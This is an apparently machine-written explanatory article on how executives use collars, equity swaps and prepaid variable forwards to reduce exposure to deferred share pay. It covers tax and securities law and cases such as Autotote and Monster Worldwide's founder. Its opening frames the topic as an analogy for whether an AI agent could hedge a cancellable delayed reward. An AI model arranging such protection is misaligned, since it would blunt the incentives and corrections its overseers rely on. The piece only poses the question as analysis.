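# How executives hedge and pledge shares to escape deferred pay, and whether AI agents could do the same

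## How vesting ties pay to the share price, and how a hedge cuts the tie

Listed companies pay their senior executives partly in shares, which they usually hand over only after the executive has worked for some further years or met a target. An executive whose decisions damage the company should then lose money along with its owners. But she can privately undo part of this arrangement by buying derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, here the company's share), selling other shares she already owns, or borrowing against her holding. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools and little supervision, might be promised a delayed reward that the giver can cancel. Could it similarly arrange to lose nothing if the reward is cancelled? The answer depends on what a hedge protects against, and executive pay is a good example to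 start with because the contracts are standard and the calculations are simple.

Fabisik, who studies chief executives' loans against their shares, reports that in 2018 stock awards made up 45% of the total pay of chief executives in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies.

### Why companies pay late and in shares

Owners want the company to be worth more, but the executive who runs it bears the effort and unpopularity of hard decisions, and without shares she gets little of the gain. Owners cannot pay her directly for her effort because they cannot observe it, and the quality of a strategic decision may take years to show. *Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) builds a theory of deferred pay on this delay. One of its examples is a bank's risk management, which faces a real test only in a crisis.

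In their model the executive makes a single hidden choice at the start, between a careful action and an easier one. The careful action costs her an extra amount, Δk. Signals about her choice then arrive over time, such as profits, loan defaults or annual reviews. The company promises payments that depend on the signals so far, and it cannot pay her less than zero. She takes the careful action only if

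(expected value of her pay after the careful action) − (expected value of her pay after the easy action) ≥ Δk.

Waiting helps the company because a longer record is better evidence of which action the executive took. As an invented example, suppose that a good year is 1.5 times as likely after the careful action, that the years are independent, and that the executive does not mind risk. Three good years in a row are then about 3.4 times as likely after the careful action. If L is the ratio for the record that earns the bonus, each dollar of expected bonus gives her 1 − 1/L dollars of reason to be careful. To offset Δk, the extra cost to her of the careful action, the company must promise an expected bonus of Δk/(1 − 1/L). That is $3.00 per dollar of Δk if the bonus depends on one year and about $1.42 if it depends on three.

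Delay also has a cost, because the executive is more impatient than the company. If she discounts future money at 10% a year and the company at 5%, the company's bill in today's money is about $3.14 when it pays after one year and $1.63 after three. The bill is lowest in the sixth year, at about $1.45, and then rises. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021), the published version of the theory, treats the timing of pay as this trade-off between better information and the cost of waiting.

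Paying an executive too early does more harm than wasting money on weak evidence of her performance. In *Paying for Long-Term Performance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Fried (2009) consider an executive whose reward depends on the share price at the end of the year. She may make transactions that improve this year's result but leave the company with large hidden risks, in which case she earns more by destroying value. Or she may make the accounts look better than they should.

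Companies apply the idea mostly through restricted stock and stock options. Restricted stock is a grant of shares that the executive does not yet own outright, and a stock option is a right to buy shares at a set price. Both vest, meaning they become hers to keep, on a certain date or once she has met a condition. Until then the award is unvested, and she forfeits it if she resigns or misses the condition. Some contracts also have a malus clause, which lets the company cancel pay it has not yet delivered, typically after misconduct or a heavy loss comes to light. Some have a clawback clause, which lets the company take back pay it has already delivered.

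Vesting usually ends the tie between pay and the share price sooner than it should in theory. Bebchuk and Fried observed that executives could generally sell as soon as their awards vested, and that most did. They proposed that shares granted for a year's work should vest at the end of that year, so that an executive would keep them even if she left immediately. She would then have to wait a further fixed period before selling them. This restriction works only if she cannot get the effect of a sale by other means, so they wanted companies to forbid hedging by contract.

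### A collar on 100,000 unvested shares

A hedge is a position that gains when something its holder already has loses value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, has used much the same definition since 1988 and cites it in its rule *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors*, which took effect in 2019. The building blocks are two kinds of option traded between investors and banks. A put gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike. A call gives its buyer the right to buy a share at the strike, and if the buyer uses that right, the seller must supply the share or pay the difference.

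A collar combines a bought put with a sold call on the same shares. The put sets a floor under their value and the call sets a ceiling. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009) explain in *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* that most collars corporate insiders use cost nothing at the outset, because the money from selling the call pays for the put.

Suppose an executive holds 100,000 unvested shares at a price of $50, worth $5.0m in total. She buys puts on 100,000 shares from a bank at a strike price of $45 and sells the bank calls on 100,000 shares at $60. The premiums cancel out, and the contracts settle in cash, so no shares change hands. The table leaves out tax and interest.

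| Final share price | Shares alone | Shares with the collar | Collar alone, after she forfeits the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.0m | $4.5m | gain of $2.5m |
| $50 | $5.0m | $5.0m | nothing |
| $90 | $9.0m | $6.0m | debt of $3.0m |

At $20, the puts pay $25 a share, or $2.5m, and raise her total from $2.0m to $4.5m. At $50, both sets of options expire worthless. At $90, she owes the bank $30 a share on the calls, or $3.0m, and keeps $6.0m of the $9.0m her shares are worth. The collar cuts the difference between her outcomes at $20 and $90 from $7.0m to $1.5m.

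The collar weakens her incentive to manage carefully. Suppose that careful management would shift 25 percentage points of probability from the $20 outcome to the $90 outcome, and that she would want at least $0.5m in return for the extra effort. With the shares alone, care raises her expected wealth by a quarter of $7.0m, or $1.75m, so she makes the effort. The collar reduces that gain to a quarter of $1.5m, or $375,000, which is too little to persuade her. The company has paid exactly what it promised, but the inequality in the theory fails because it counted only the company's payments, and she now also has a contract with a bank that pays her when the share price is low.

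She might forfeit the shares while the collar is still open, either because she leaves for a competitor or because the company invokes a malus clause. The collar would stay in force, since the bank's contract depends on the share price and doesn't mention her employment. She would then, in effect, be betting against the company's shares. If the price ends at $20, she collects $2.5m on shares she no longer has any claim to. If it ends at $90, she owes $3.0m and has no shares to offset the debt.

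Write S for the final price and v for the fate of the award, with v = 1 if the shares vest and v = 0 if she forfeits them. Her payoff on each share is

vS + max(45 − S, 0) − max(S − 60, 0).

The last two terms are the put and the call, and neither depends on v. Forfeiture therefore costs her S, the full price of the share, with or without the collar. At a share price of $20, forfeiture leaves her with $2.5m instead of $4.5m, a loss of $2.0m. At $50 she loses $5.0m, and at $90 she ends up with minus $3.0m instead of $6.0m, a loss of $9.0m. An executive with no hedge would lose the same three amounts.

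The holder of an unvested award thus has two exposures. Price exposure is how much she gains or loses when the share price moves, and forfeiture exposure is how much she loses if the company cancels the award or takes it back. The collar removes most of her price exposure but leaves her forfeiture exposure unchanged. If care at work also lowers her chance of forfeiture by ten percentage points, that reduction is worth an expected $0.5m to her at a final share price of $50, whether or not she has hedged. Bebchuk and Fried's blocked shares create the opposite combination once they vest, because the executive can resign without losing them but still gains or loses when the share price moves.

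The collar pays according to the share price, whether or not she keeps the award, so it does not insure her against forfeiture. It can look like such insurance when one event causes both losses. If a scandal sends the price to $20 and the company cancels the award, she ends up with $2.5m, while an unhedged colleague ends up with nothing. But she would have received the $2.5m anyway, and the cancellation still costs her $2.0m. If she resigns or the board dismisses her while the share price is soaring, she loses the award and owes $3.0m on the collar. She could avoid the risk of that debt by buying the puts and selling no calls, but then she would have to pay for the puts. To insure against forfeiture itself, she would need a contract that pays out when the award is lost, whatever the share price does.

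### Hedging shares that one cannot hand over

The example settles in cash because an executive can seldom deliver or pledge unvested shares. She does not own them yet, and a lender or buyer who accepted them would lose them if she forfeited them. This rules out some of the usual instruments. In a prepaid variable forward, the holder receives cash now and delivers shares later, with the number depending on the price at that time. The SEC notes that the holder pledges the maximum number of shares to the buyer when signing. To join an exchange fund, she would have to hand over her shares in return for a stake in a pool of shares from insiders of many companies. A cash-settled collar or swap requires no delivery of shares, but she might still owe the bank $3.0m, so it will look to her other assets for security.

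*Executives and hedging* (Schizer, 2000) found that American executives were relatively free to hedge stock, but that securities and tax law together blocked them from hedging option grants. Contractual limits on hedging were rare. In 2009, Bebchuk and Fried wrote that boards still generally allowed executives to hedge awards before and after vesting, though most large American companies have since adopted policies against it.

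The easier course is to hedge shares she already owns. Let the same executive hold 100,000 vested shares besides the 100,000 unvested ones, and let her put the collar on the vested block. At a final price of $20 her whole holding is worth $6.5m instead of $4.0m, and at $90 it is worth $15.0m instead of $18.0m. The collar has added $2.5m and subtracted $3.0m, just as it did before. Nobody has touched the unvested award, but her wealth has become less sensitive to the share price by the same amount as if she had hedged the award directly. She is also safer. If she forfeits the award at $90, she can meet the calls out of her vested shares and keep $6.0m, with no debt. (Forfeiture still costs her $9.0m.)

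An executive's incentives therefore depend on how exposed her total wealth is to the share price, and a rule that covers only her unvested shares covers only part of it. She can reduce that exposure without derivatives. Colonnello, Curatola and Xia found that executives largely neutralised grants of restricted stock by selling a comparable amount of unrestricted shares.

An executive can also hedge without trading her own company's shares. Cao and Wei (2008), in *Incentive stocks and options with trading restrictions*, analyse an employee who may not bet against her employer's shares and instead takes a position in something that moves with them, such as an industry index. The position makes her total wealth less sensitive to the share price, and Cao and Wei conclude that nobody should take the incentive effect of restricted awards for granted. Whalley (2006), in *Should executives hedge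 their stock options and, if so, how?*, finds that the benefit of such a hedge depends on, among other things, how closely the two prices move together and how long the award has left before vesting. Under the standard formula, the best hedge of this kind removes a fraction of the variance equal to the square of the correlation, so an index with a correlation of 0.7 removes about half. The remaining variance is specific to the company, and it is the part an executive can most influence. An index hedge therefore probably harms her incentives less than a collar that removes the same amount of risk.

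It is not known how often executives hedge unvested awards, and there seems to be no dataset that isolates those hedges. In 2009, Bettis and colleagues studied what they believed to be the most complete collection of insiders' hedges, with just over 2,000 transactions from 1996 to 2006. Where the filings gave the details, they recorded the type of instrument, the date, the number of shares, the length of the contract and, for collars and forwards, the floor and ceiling prices. They did not record whether the shares had vested. They found that the average collar covered about 30% of the insider's ownership, which is evidence about price exposure across a whole holding. It cannot show how many executives escaped the terms of an unvested award, and some of the insiders were outside shareholders with large stakes and no award to escape.

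### Why executives hedge

Many executives hedge for the ordinary reason that their salary, career and much of their savings depend on one company. A financial adviser would tell them to spread that risk. *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives (Digest Summary)* (Wildy, 2013) describes a hypothetical head of a drug developer who believes in her company's future and has 75% of her wealth tied to its share price. When the retired chairman of the toy maker Hasbro hedged more than a million of his shares, he said he wanted to diversify, raise cash and fund charitable pledges.

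An executive who wants to diversify may prefer a collar to a sale, because a sale triggers capital gains tax at once, while a collar with enough distance between floor and ceiling lets her defer the tax. She also keeps her dividends and her votes, which matter to a founder who wants to keep control. Wildy adds that a sale may send investors a bad signal and that company rules may forbid it. Most of these reasons do not apply to unvested shares, which she could not have sold anyway. Hedging them gets around the restriction that gave the award its purpose, and diversification is the only argument for allowing it.

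That case has some force for shareholders too. They typically hold many companies, so they can accept one of them taking a gamble that is good on average, while an executive with everything in one share may turn it down. The SEC accepts that hedging could in some circumstances bring her appetite for risk closer to that of the shareholders and so improve the company's investments. It also accepts that hedging could instead weaken her incentive to raise the company's value, an incentive the company has paid to create. *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk through Investment Banks* (Dye and Sridhar, 2016) points out that hedging lets executives undo some of the incentives in their contracts and makes what they receive differ from what the company pays.

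Executives may also hedge, less respectably, because they know bad news is coming. A hedge attracts less notice than a sale, because American insiders report it in a part of the filing that fewer data services pass on. The published version of *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015) concludes that collars and forwards look more like strategic timing, while exchange funds look like diversification. The difference makes sense because an exchange fund can take months to assemble, which is too long for an executive with urgent bad news. But according to the SEC, the same study did not link hedging to significant changes in investment, company risk or the management of reported earnings.

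## Equity swaps and collars, from Autotote in 1994 to the records of 1996 to 2006

The first hedge to draw wide attention to this practice was an equity swap. On 18 March 1994 Lorne Weil, the chief executive of Autotote, an American supplier of gambling equipment, signed a five-year contract with Bankers Trust. It covered 500,000 of his Autotote shares, then worth $13.4m. Under the terms given in *A Survey of Corporate Risk Management* (Bishop, 1996), Weil agreed to pay the bank any dividends on the shares and any rise in their value. The bank agreed to pay him any fall in their value, plus the income from investing $13.4m elsewhere, about 1.75% a year.

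In their 2009 draft, Bettis and colleagues say the bank paid LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to one another, minus 2%. LIBOR was near 4% that spring, so this roughly agrees with the other description, which gives a rate of 1.75%. At 1.75%, Weil would receive about $235,000 a year. He would have made about $268,000 a year more before tax if he had sold the shares and earned the full LIBOR rate on the money. That difference was in effect the price of the swap. Autotote's shares then fell by 20%, a loss of about $2.7m on $13.4m, which the bank would have to cover if the price stayed down until the contract ended.

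Weil's motive seems to have been ordinary. Bishop thought he only wanted a smaller tax bill. In *Executive Equity Swaps and Corporate Insider Holdings*, Bolster, Chance and Rich (1996) write that the attractions of such a swap include more current income, as well as keeping the votes and deferring tax, which a collar also allows. They warn that a swap can bring back the conflict of interest between managers and owners.

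The swap covered only part of Weil's stake in the company. Chance (1995), in *Equity Swaps*, records that he also held 300,000 other shares, warrants to buy 500,000 more and options on 1.7m. If each warrant and option gained or lost 50 cents when the share price moved by a dollar, the swap cut his exposure from the equivalent of 1.9m shares to 1.4m, or by about 26%. He already owned the swapped shares, so the contract had nothing to do with forfeiture.

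### The cash flows on a $10m swap

Weil exchanged the return on his shares for interest, but an executive can also exchange the return on her shares for the return on a share index. Suppose she owns shares worth $10m. She agrees to pay a bank the return on them for one year, and in exchange the bank will pay her the return on $10m of the index. If the shares fall by 30% and the index rises by 5%, the bank pays her $3.0m for the fall in her shares, because the return she owes is negative, and $0.5m for the rise in the index. Chance points out that one party makes both payments whenever one side falls and the other rises. She receives $3.5m in total and loses $3.0m on her shares.

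The table adds two other outcomes and leaves out fees, dividends and tax.

| Her shares | Index | Swap payment | Value of her shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fall 30% | rises 5% | receives $3.5m | $7.0m | $10.5m |
| rise 30% | rises 5% | pays $2.5m | $13.0m | $10.5m |
| fall 30% | falls 10% | receives $2.0m | $7.0m | $9.0m |

If N is the amount, r the return on her shares and i the return on the index, her shares end at N(1 + r) and the swap pays her N(i − r). The sum is N(1 + i), which does not depend on her own company's return. A collar leaves its holder some gain or loss between the floor and the ceiling, whereas after a full swap she gains nothing from any rise in the share price.

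If her shares do well, she has to find $2.5m in cash, although her gain is in shares she has not sold. Weil's contract postponed this problem by settling the change in the share price only at the end of the five years. The bank now bears the risk of a fall in the shares. It will normally offset that risk by selling borrowed shares in the market, so the bank ends up selling shares in her place.

### What American law allowed

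Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to a listed company's directors, its senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of its shares. These insiders may not sell short more of the company's shares than they own. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. An SEC rule sets the same limit for derivatives that gain when the share price falls, so an insider may hold them on no more shares than she owns. Weil owned 800,000 shares and had swapped 500,000, so he could have hedged another 300,000. Options to buy shares don't count as shares owned, which helps explain why Schizer found that executives could hedge stock but not option grants.

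Insider trading law forbids hedging on important private information, just as it forbids selling on it. Shareholders can also sue an executive for breach of duty if she secretly hedges her incentive pay. In practice, the risk of punishment seems to have been small. In 2009, Bettis and colleagues knew of no enforcement action that centred on an insider's use of a derivative to trade on inside information.

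Tax law did more to change which instruments insiders chose. Until 1997 an owner could remove all her risk by selling borrowed shares while keeping her own, and still owe no capital gains tax. Wood LLP's *Equity Swaps As Sales* reasoned that a swap was less like a sale than this, so there was even less reason to tax it as one. The Taxpayer Relief Act of 1997 ended the advantage by taxing a swap immediately as a sale of the underlying shares. A wide enough collar was not taxed this way. Bettis and colleagues found 21 collars in 1996 and 131 in 2000, but never more than seven swaps a year before 2003.

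### What outsiders could see

Weil reported his swap as an insider sale. Chance heard that other executives were not reporting theirs, because the swapped shares were a small part of their holdings and nobody was sure that a swap counted as a sale. The SEC soon required fuller reporting. On 28 September 1994 a *Wall Street Journal* headline announced that equity swaps now required a filing, and the revised reporting rules in the Federal Register (1996) included a separate section on swaps. Bishop doubted that the fuller requirements had been entirely effective. By 2005 the SEC was describing section 16(a) of the Act as requiring insiders to report any purchase or sale of a swap agreement on their company's shares. In 2011 the SEC readopted its rules on who counts as an owner, so that they would continue to apply to people who trade such swaps.

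Hedges were hard to find even when insiders reported them. Insiders report ordinary purchases and sales in the first table of Form 4 and derivatives in the second, usually with the important terms in a footnote. Some described their contracts in detail, while others gave little more than the type of instrument. Bettis and colleagues could establish the floor and ceiling for 386 of 450 collars. They almost never learned how much an insider had borrowed against a collar, so outsiders generally could not tell whether she had also turned her shares into cash.

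Until June 2003 most insiders filed on paper, so a search of electronic filings missed their reports. Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung searched by keyword for prepaid variable forwards and found 74 between 1996 and 2002. Bettis and colleagues found 444 over the same years because their data supplier had people read the paper forms. An ordinary investor searching electronic filings would have missed about five in six of these contracts.

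The annual proxy statement, which lists how many shares a company's leaders own, did not show the hedge either, because a hedge does not change those numbers. A reader would have counted 800,000 shares for Weil, though he bore the risk of only 300,000. Investment Executive's *SEC looks at how insiders use exchange funds* reports that the SEC later investigated whether insiders had used derivatives to obscure their selling during the late-1990s boom. The disclosure rules for exchange funds were still unclear at that time.

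An executive can avoid a personal filing by having her company hedge. Bishop describes a study of 50 American gold-mining companies by Peter Tufano of Harvard Business School. About 85% of them managed their exposure to the gold price between 1990 and 1993. Tufano found no sign that they did so to raise the company's value, since those most at risk of financial distress hedged no more than the others. But companies whose managers owned many shares hedged more, and those whose managers held many options hedged less. Both patterns fit the managers' own interests, because options are worth more when the share price is volatile. These are correlations, though, and gold mining is unusual in that shareholders can easily hedge the gold price themselves.

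### Who hedged, and how much

*Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) was the first large study of these filings. It covered 85 collars that insiders at 65 companies opened between January 1996 and December 1998. Most of the insiders were senior. The share price had typically risen sharply before the hedge, but did not fall significantly afterwards relative to the study's benchmarks. On average, the hedges cut the insider's effective ownership by about 25%. Effective ownership is the number of unhedged shares that would gain or lose as much as the hedged holding when the price moves.

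The larger collection, from 1996 to 2006, contains 2,010 hedges. The figures below come from the 2009 draft, which is marked preliminary. It lists 1,181 insiders and 911 companies, but these totals are exactly the sums of its yearly counts, so an insider or company with hedges in two different years appears to be counted twice. The real numbers are probably lower.

| Instrument | Hedges | Busiest year | Chief executives and chairmen among the hedgers | Average share of holding covered | Median share |
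|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collars | 450 | 2000 | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Prepaid variable forwards | 983 | 2002 | 28% | 28% | 18% |
| Exchange funds | 441 | 2000 | 41% | 9% | 4% |
| Equity swaps | 136 | 2005 | 18% | 33% | 15% |

Officers below the chief executive opened 40% of the collars. The swaps are a poor guide to executive pay because outside owners of more than 10% of the company made up 58% of swap users. A few very large hedges also raise the averages. The average collar covered shares worth $36.2m, while the median was $5.3m.

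The average hedger put a collar on 31% of her holding and kept about three-quarters of her exposure to the share price. Her incentives were weaker, but she still lost a good deal of money if the company did badly. The median collar had a floor about 10% below the current price, a ceiling 41% above it and a life of almost three years. Under the standard option formula, with an interest rate of 5% and annual share volatility of 40% to 50%, such a collar at first removes about four-fifths of the exposure from the shares it covers. Four-fifths of 31% is about 25%, which agrees with the cut in effective ownership in the 2001 study.

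Few insiders reported hedging. In 2000, the busiest year, the collection includes hedges by 217 insiders at 163 companies. The United States had roughly 7,000 listed companies then, so about 2% had an insider who reported a hedge. If each company had ten directors and senior officers, which is a low guess, about 0.3% of insiders reported one. The true share of insiders who hedged was higher, since some did not report, but even several times 0.3% would be a small minority.

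Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years since 2006. *Trading Away Incentives* (Colonnello, Curatola and Xia, 2022) follows American executives from 1992 to 2020, but it covers purchases and sales of shares, not derivatives. Company policies give only indirect evidence. In *Survey Results*, a February 2009 poll on TheCorporateCounsel.net, 33 of 90 companies prohibited hedges such as collars and forward sales. Most of the rest presumably let insiders decide, but the poll did not record how many had hedged.

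### Private information, or a hedge after a price rise

Share prices fell after many of these hedges. The insiders may have known of bad news and used a hedge as a less visible sale. Or a rise in the share price may have left them with too much of their wealth in one company, and the price then fell back, as often happens after a large rise. Both explanations predict a rise before the hedge, and the draft reports such a rise for all four instruments. Telling them apart requires comparing the hedgers' companies with others whose shares had also risen.

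Bettis and colleagues made several comparisons, the first with companies of similar size in the same industry. A second also required that insiders had recently sold a similar fraction of their company's shares in the open market. The table gives the difference in return, in percentage points, over 250 trading days, or about a year.

| Instrument | Year before, against similar companies | Year after, against similar companies | Year after, against similar companies with insider sales |
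|---|---|---|---|
| Collars | +40 | −22 | −8 |
| Prepaid variable forwards | +17 | −8 | −9 |
| Exchange funds | +37 | +11 | +9 |
| Equity swaps | +25 | −29 | +11 |

Insider sales are the fairer comparison for collars, because those companies' shares had risen almost as much beforehand, with a gap of only 2.5 points. With this comparison, the later shortfall shrinks from 22 points to 8. If there were no true difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. Most of the fall after collars therefore also happened at companies whose insiders had sold. Hedgers may still have acted on private information, because insiders who sell may also know of bad news. If they do, the comparison removes some of the effect of that information along with the ordinary fall after a rise. The 8 points are therefore better evidence on whether hedgers knew more than sellers than on whether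 hedgers had private information at all.

The result for forwards looks stronger on this test, since the shortfall stays at about 9 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. But it depends on the benchmark, because the companies did no worse than the market as a whole when larger companies count for more in the average. There are too few swaps to support a conclusion, and their shortfall of 29 points becomes a gain of 11 when the comparison changes.

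Exchange funds are evidence against the idea that a price rise alone explains the later falls. The shares that insiders put into them had risen almost as much as the collared ones, relative to similar companies, but then outperformed those companies. This may be because a fund takes a long time to assemble. It may also be because the bank that runs the fund chooses which shares to admit and has good reason to reject those that look overpriced. Some of the difference between funds and collars may therefore reflect the bank's choices rather than the insiders' motives.

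Another test is how often a collar ended up protecting its owner. In 58% of the cases with known terms, the share price was below the floor at expiry. The price would have ended below such a floor in 39% of cases at companies of similar size in the same industry, and in 50% at the companies with insider sales. The gap between 58% and 50% could easily be chance.

Lawsuits are the best evidence that some hedgers knew of trouble. Shareholders brought securities-fraud class actions against 17% of the collar companies in the year after the collar, up from 4% in the year before. They sued 7% of matched companies in the year after insider sales, and the gap between 17% and 7% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Collar companies also corrected their published earnings more often than the matched companies, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

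Lawsuits partly depend on the share price, because shareholders sue when they have lost money. Lawyers also cite insiders' trades as evidence that managers knew the truth, so a hedge may attract a suit. Exchange-fund companies were also sued more often, 20% within two years against 10% of similar companies, even though their shares did better. Something else about companies whose insiders hedge probably attracts suits, perhaps their frequent acquisitions.

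The 2001 study found no significant fall after collars. The later draft, which did find one, attributes the difference mainly to its larger sample, but the dates of the collars may matter as much. Only 122 of the 450 collars in the larger sample date from 1996 to 1998, the years the first study covered, while 209 date from 2000 and 2001, when technology shares were collapsing. An insider who thought the whole market was overvalued could have hedged then without knowing anything special about her own company. Comparing companies within an industry removes only part of this effect, because the most highly valued companies in an industry had the furthest to fall.

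The draft also reports no overall tendency for insiders to hedge more at companies with volatile shares, and only weak evidence of one for collars. Such a tendency would be expected if insiders hedged to diversify their risk. Companies with hedging insiders had fewer independent directors, which may mean that friendly boards let executives weaken their own incentives.

In the published version of 2015, Bettis and colleagues still judge that collars and forwards fit strategic timing better, but they also consider a more favourable reason for boards to allow them. An executive with a great deal of overvalued stock may be tempted to keep the price up by any means, and a hedge reduces her gain from doing so. They also report that insiders hedge more when they own more of the company and when it is under closer scrutiny from the capital market. A board could have a good reason to permit a hedge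 that the insider then times for her own benefit.

The evidence makes it likely that some insiders hedged ahead of bad news, but the 22-point shortfall overstates how much they knew. Averages cannot show which insiders did so, and a large profit does not prove that a particular one did. In November 2005 Maurice Greenberg, the former chief executive of the insurer AIG, hedged 4.42m AIG shares with a prepaid variable forward at around $67 a share. When he settled it in 2008 the shares stood at $1.97, and Bettis and colleagues put his gain at more than $230m. They cite the case as an example of possible opportunism, and note that he made the contract through an investment firm he ran, which made it harder to see. But Greenberg had left as chief executive months before he hedged, after an accounting scandal, and AIG's shares collapsed in the financial crisis, almost three years after the hedge.

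## Prepaid variable forwards and the contracts of Monster Worldwide's founder

Greenberg hedged his AIG shares with a prepaid variable forward, the instrument used in almost half the hedges in the records from 1996 to 2006. The shareholder receives most of her shares' value in cash up front and usually settles with the bank in shares two to five years later.

### Cash now, shares later

Suppose an executive owns 1m vested shares priced at $40. She signs a three-year contract with a floor of $40 and a cap of $50, and the bank pays her $34m. According to *Rubenstein v. Knight-Swift Transportation Holdings Inc* (Failla, 2023), a federal court ruling on a founder's contracts, banks calculate such payments by multiplying the number of shares by the floor price, here $40m, and subtracting a discount. They apply the discount largely because they must wait years for the shares. The executive pledges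 all 1m shares so the bank can be sure of delivery.

Write F for the floor, C for the cap and S for the share price at settlement. For each share in the contract she delivers

- one share, if S is at or below F;
- F/S of a share, if S is between F and C;
- (F + S − C)/S of a share, if S is above C.

| Final share price | Shares delivered | Value delivered | Value of shares kept | Total with the $34m |
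|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 1,000,000 | $30m | nothing | $34m |
| $45 | 888,889 | $40m | $5m | $39m |
| $50 | 800,000 | $40m | $10m | $44m |
| $60 | 833,333 | $50m | $10m | $44m |

The number of shares delivered falls until the price reaches $50 and then rises again. It rises because the bank is entitled to all further gains above the cap and needs more shares to collect them.

At settlement she therefore has no exposure to a price below $40, because she delivers all the shares and keeps the advance whatever they are worth. Between $40 and $50, each extra dollar on the share price is worth $1m to her, as it would be without the hedge. Above $50 she gains nothing more. In the early years of the contract, while the final price is still uncertain, she has little exposure even in the middle range. Under the standard option formula, with an interest rate of 5% and annual volatility of 40%, an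 extra dollar on the share price at first adds only about 12 cents a share to her wealth, so the contract starts by removing about 88% of her exposure.

The Tax Adviser's *Estate of McKelvey highlights potential tax pitfalls of variable prepaid forward contracts* breaks the contract into a put, a call and a loan. The put and the call form a collar, which would make her shares worth between $40m and $50m at settlement. She then repays the $40m loan, which leaves her with nothing at a share price of $30, $5m at $45 and $10m at $60, as in the table. Borrowing $34m and repaying $40m after three years amounts to interest of about 5.6% a year, including whatever the bank charges for the options.

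The hedge makes so large a loan safe. A bank that lends against shares normally worries that they will fall below the value of the debt, but here it has agreed to accept the shares in full settlement however far they fall. It therefore has no reason to ask for more collateral, and the executive never has to provide more than she has already pledged. Legally, the advance is not a loan. In the case before Failla, the founder described his advance as borrowed money, but the judge rejected that description and treated the advance as the bank's payment under the contract.

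The executive keeps her votes until she delivers the shares, and the Corporate Finance Institute's *Variable Prepaid Forward Contract* lists this among the reasons critics dislike the arrangement. As the owner, she normally receives the dividends too, but a contract may give the bank some compensation for them.

None of this protects her from forfeiture. If the company can claw back the shares, she still owes it whatever it claws back. But because the bank holds the shares as security, the company may have to pursue her for cash she has already spent.

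### The tax on a sale that has not happened

Tax is a strong reason to prefer a forward to a sale. A founder's shares often cost her almost nothing, so nearly the whole price is taxable gain. If she sold 1m shares at $40 and paid the 15% federal rate of 2007, she would keep $34m. The forward in the example gives her the same $34m on signing and up to $10m of later gains, and she owes no tax until settlement. If she dies before then, the gain may never be taxed, because American law resets the cost basis of inherited assets to their value at death.

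Congress limited such deferral in 1997 with the constructive sale rule, section 1259 of the tax code. The rule taxes an owner who keeps her shares but passes on nearly all the risk as if she had sold them. It ended the tax advantage of equity swaps. It also applies to forward contracts, which it defines as contracts to deliver a "substantially fixed" amount of property for a substantially fixed price. A prepaid variable forward normally escapes because the number of shares varies, in the example from 800,000 to 1m. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepted this in a published ruling in 2003. It also agreed that the advance is not taxable on signing, since nobody can yet know which property the owner will deliver or how much.

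Congress did not define "substantially". Lanpher and Haun (2019), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for a Supreme Court hearing, complain that Congress told the Treasury to write the necessary regulations and that the Treasury had written none in more than twenty years. A Senate committee had considered a collar with a floor of $95 and a ceiling of $110 but did not decide whether it would count as a sale. The courts had to settle this in a dispute over the estate of Lanpher and Haun's client, Andrew McKelvey.

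### Andrew McKelvey's two contracts

McKelvey founded Monster Worldwide, the company behind the job site monster.com. The Tax Court calls him its founder and chief executive, but he signed his forwards eleven months after leaving office. According to the SEC complaint against him, the company announced his resignation as chairman and chief executive on 9 October 2006, during an investigation into backdated stock options, and he left the board on 30 October. The SEC also stated that he had never received options himself. His contracts therefore show how the instrument and the tax law work, but they did not weaken the incentives of anyone in office.

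The U.S. Tax Court's *Estate of McKelvey v. Commissioner* (2023) gives the terms.

| | Bank of America | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Start of contract | 11 September 2007 | 24 September 2007 |
| Share price that day | $32.91 | $33.47 |
| Shares pledged | 1,765,188 | 4,762,000 |
| Floor and cap | $30.46 and $40.58 | $30.89 and $35.77 |
| Cash advance | $50.9m | $142.6m |
| Original settlement | 11 to 24 September 2008 | 24 September 2008 |
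| Date and price of extension | 24 July 2008, $3.5m | 15 July 2008, $8.2m |
| New settlement | 1 to 12 February 2010 | 15 January 2010 |

The banks paid Monster's founder $193.6m in total, about 89% of what the shares were worth. In return, he agreed to deliver between 5.4m and 6.5m shares, or their value in cash. The Morgan Stanley contract limited his possible gain to less than $5 a share.

By July 2008 the share price had fallen to between $17 and $19, so the shares for which he had received $193.6m were worth about $114m. If he settled in September, he would have to report the gain. Instead he paid the banks $11.7m to postpone settlement by about sixteen months, with the same floors and caps.

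Lanpher and Haun explain the extensions as a bet that the share price would recover, which would have let the founder deliver fewer shares. That is hard to believe as the main reason. An expert for the IRS valued his obligations after the extensions at $110.2m, only about $4m less than the value of the shares he would otherwise have handed over, and he had paid almost three times that difference for the extensions.

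The Tax Adviser presumes that he wanted to defer the gain until his death, since he was terminally ill. His illness was public six months before the extensions, when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Former Chief Executive Officer of Monster Worldwide, Inc. Charged With Stock Options* (2007) announced that prosecutors were deferring the case against him because of his medical condition. The release is dated 23 January 2007, but the year is evidently a misprint, because the SEC (2008) announced its own settlement with him on 23 January 2008.

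McKelvey died on 27 November 2008. His estate delivered 6.52m shares in May and August 2009, then worth about $88m according to the IRS, and reported no gain. The IRS demanded $41.3m in tax.

### When an extension becomes a sale

In 2017 the Tax Court ruled for the estate. It reasoned that when McKelvey extended the contracts, he had already received his cash and had only obligations left, so he exchanged no property. Because the number of shares to be delivered was still uncertain, the court held that tax could be deferred until delivery.

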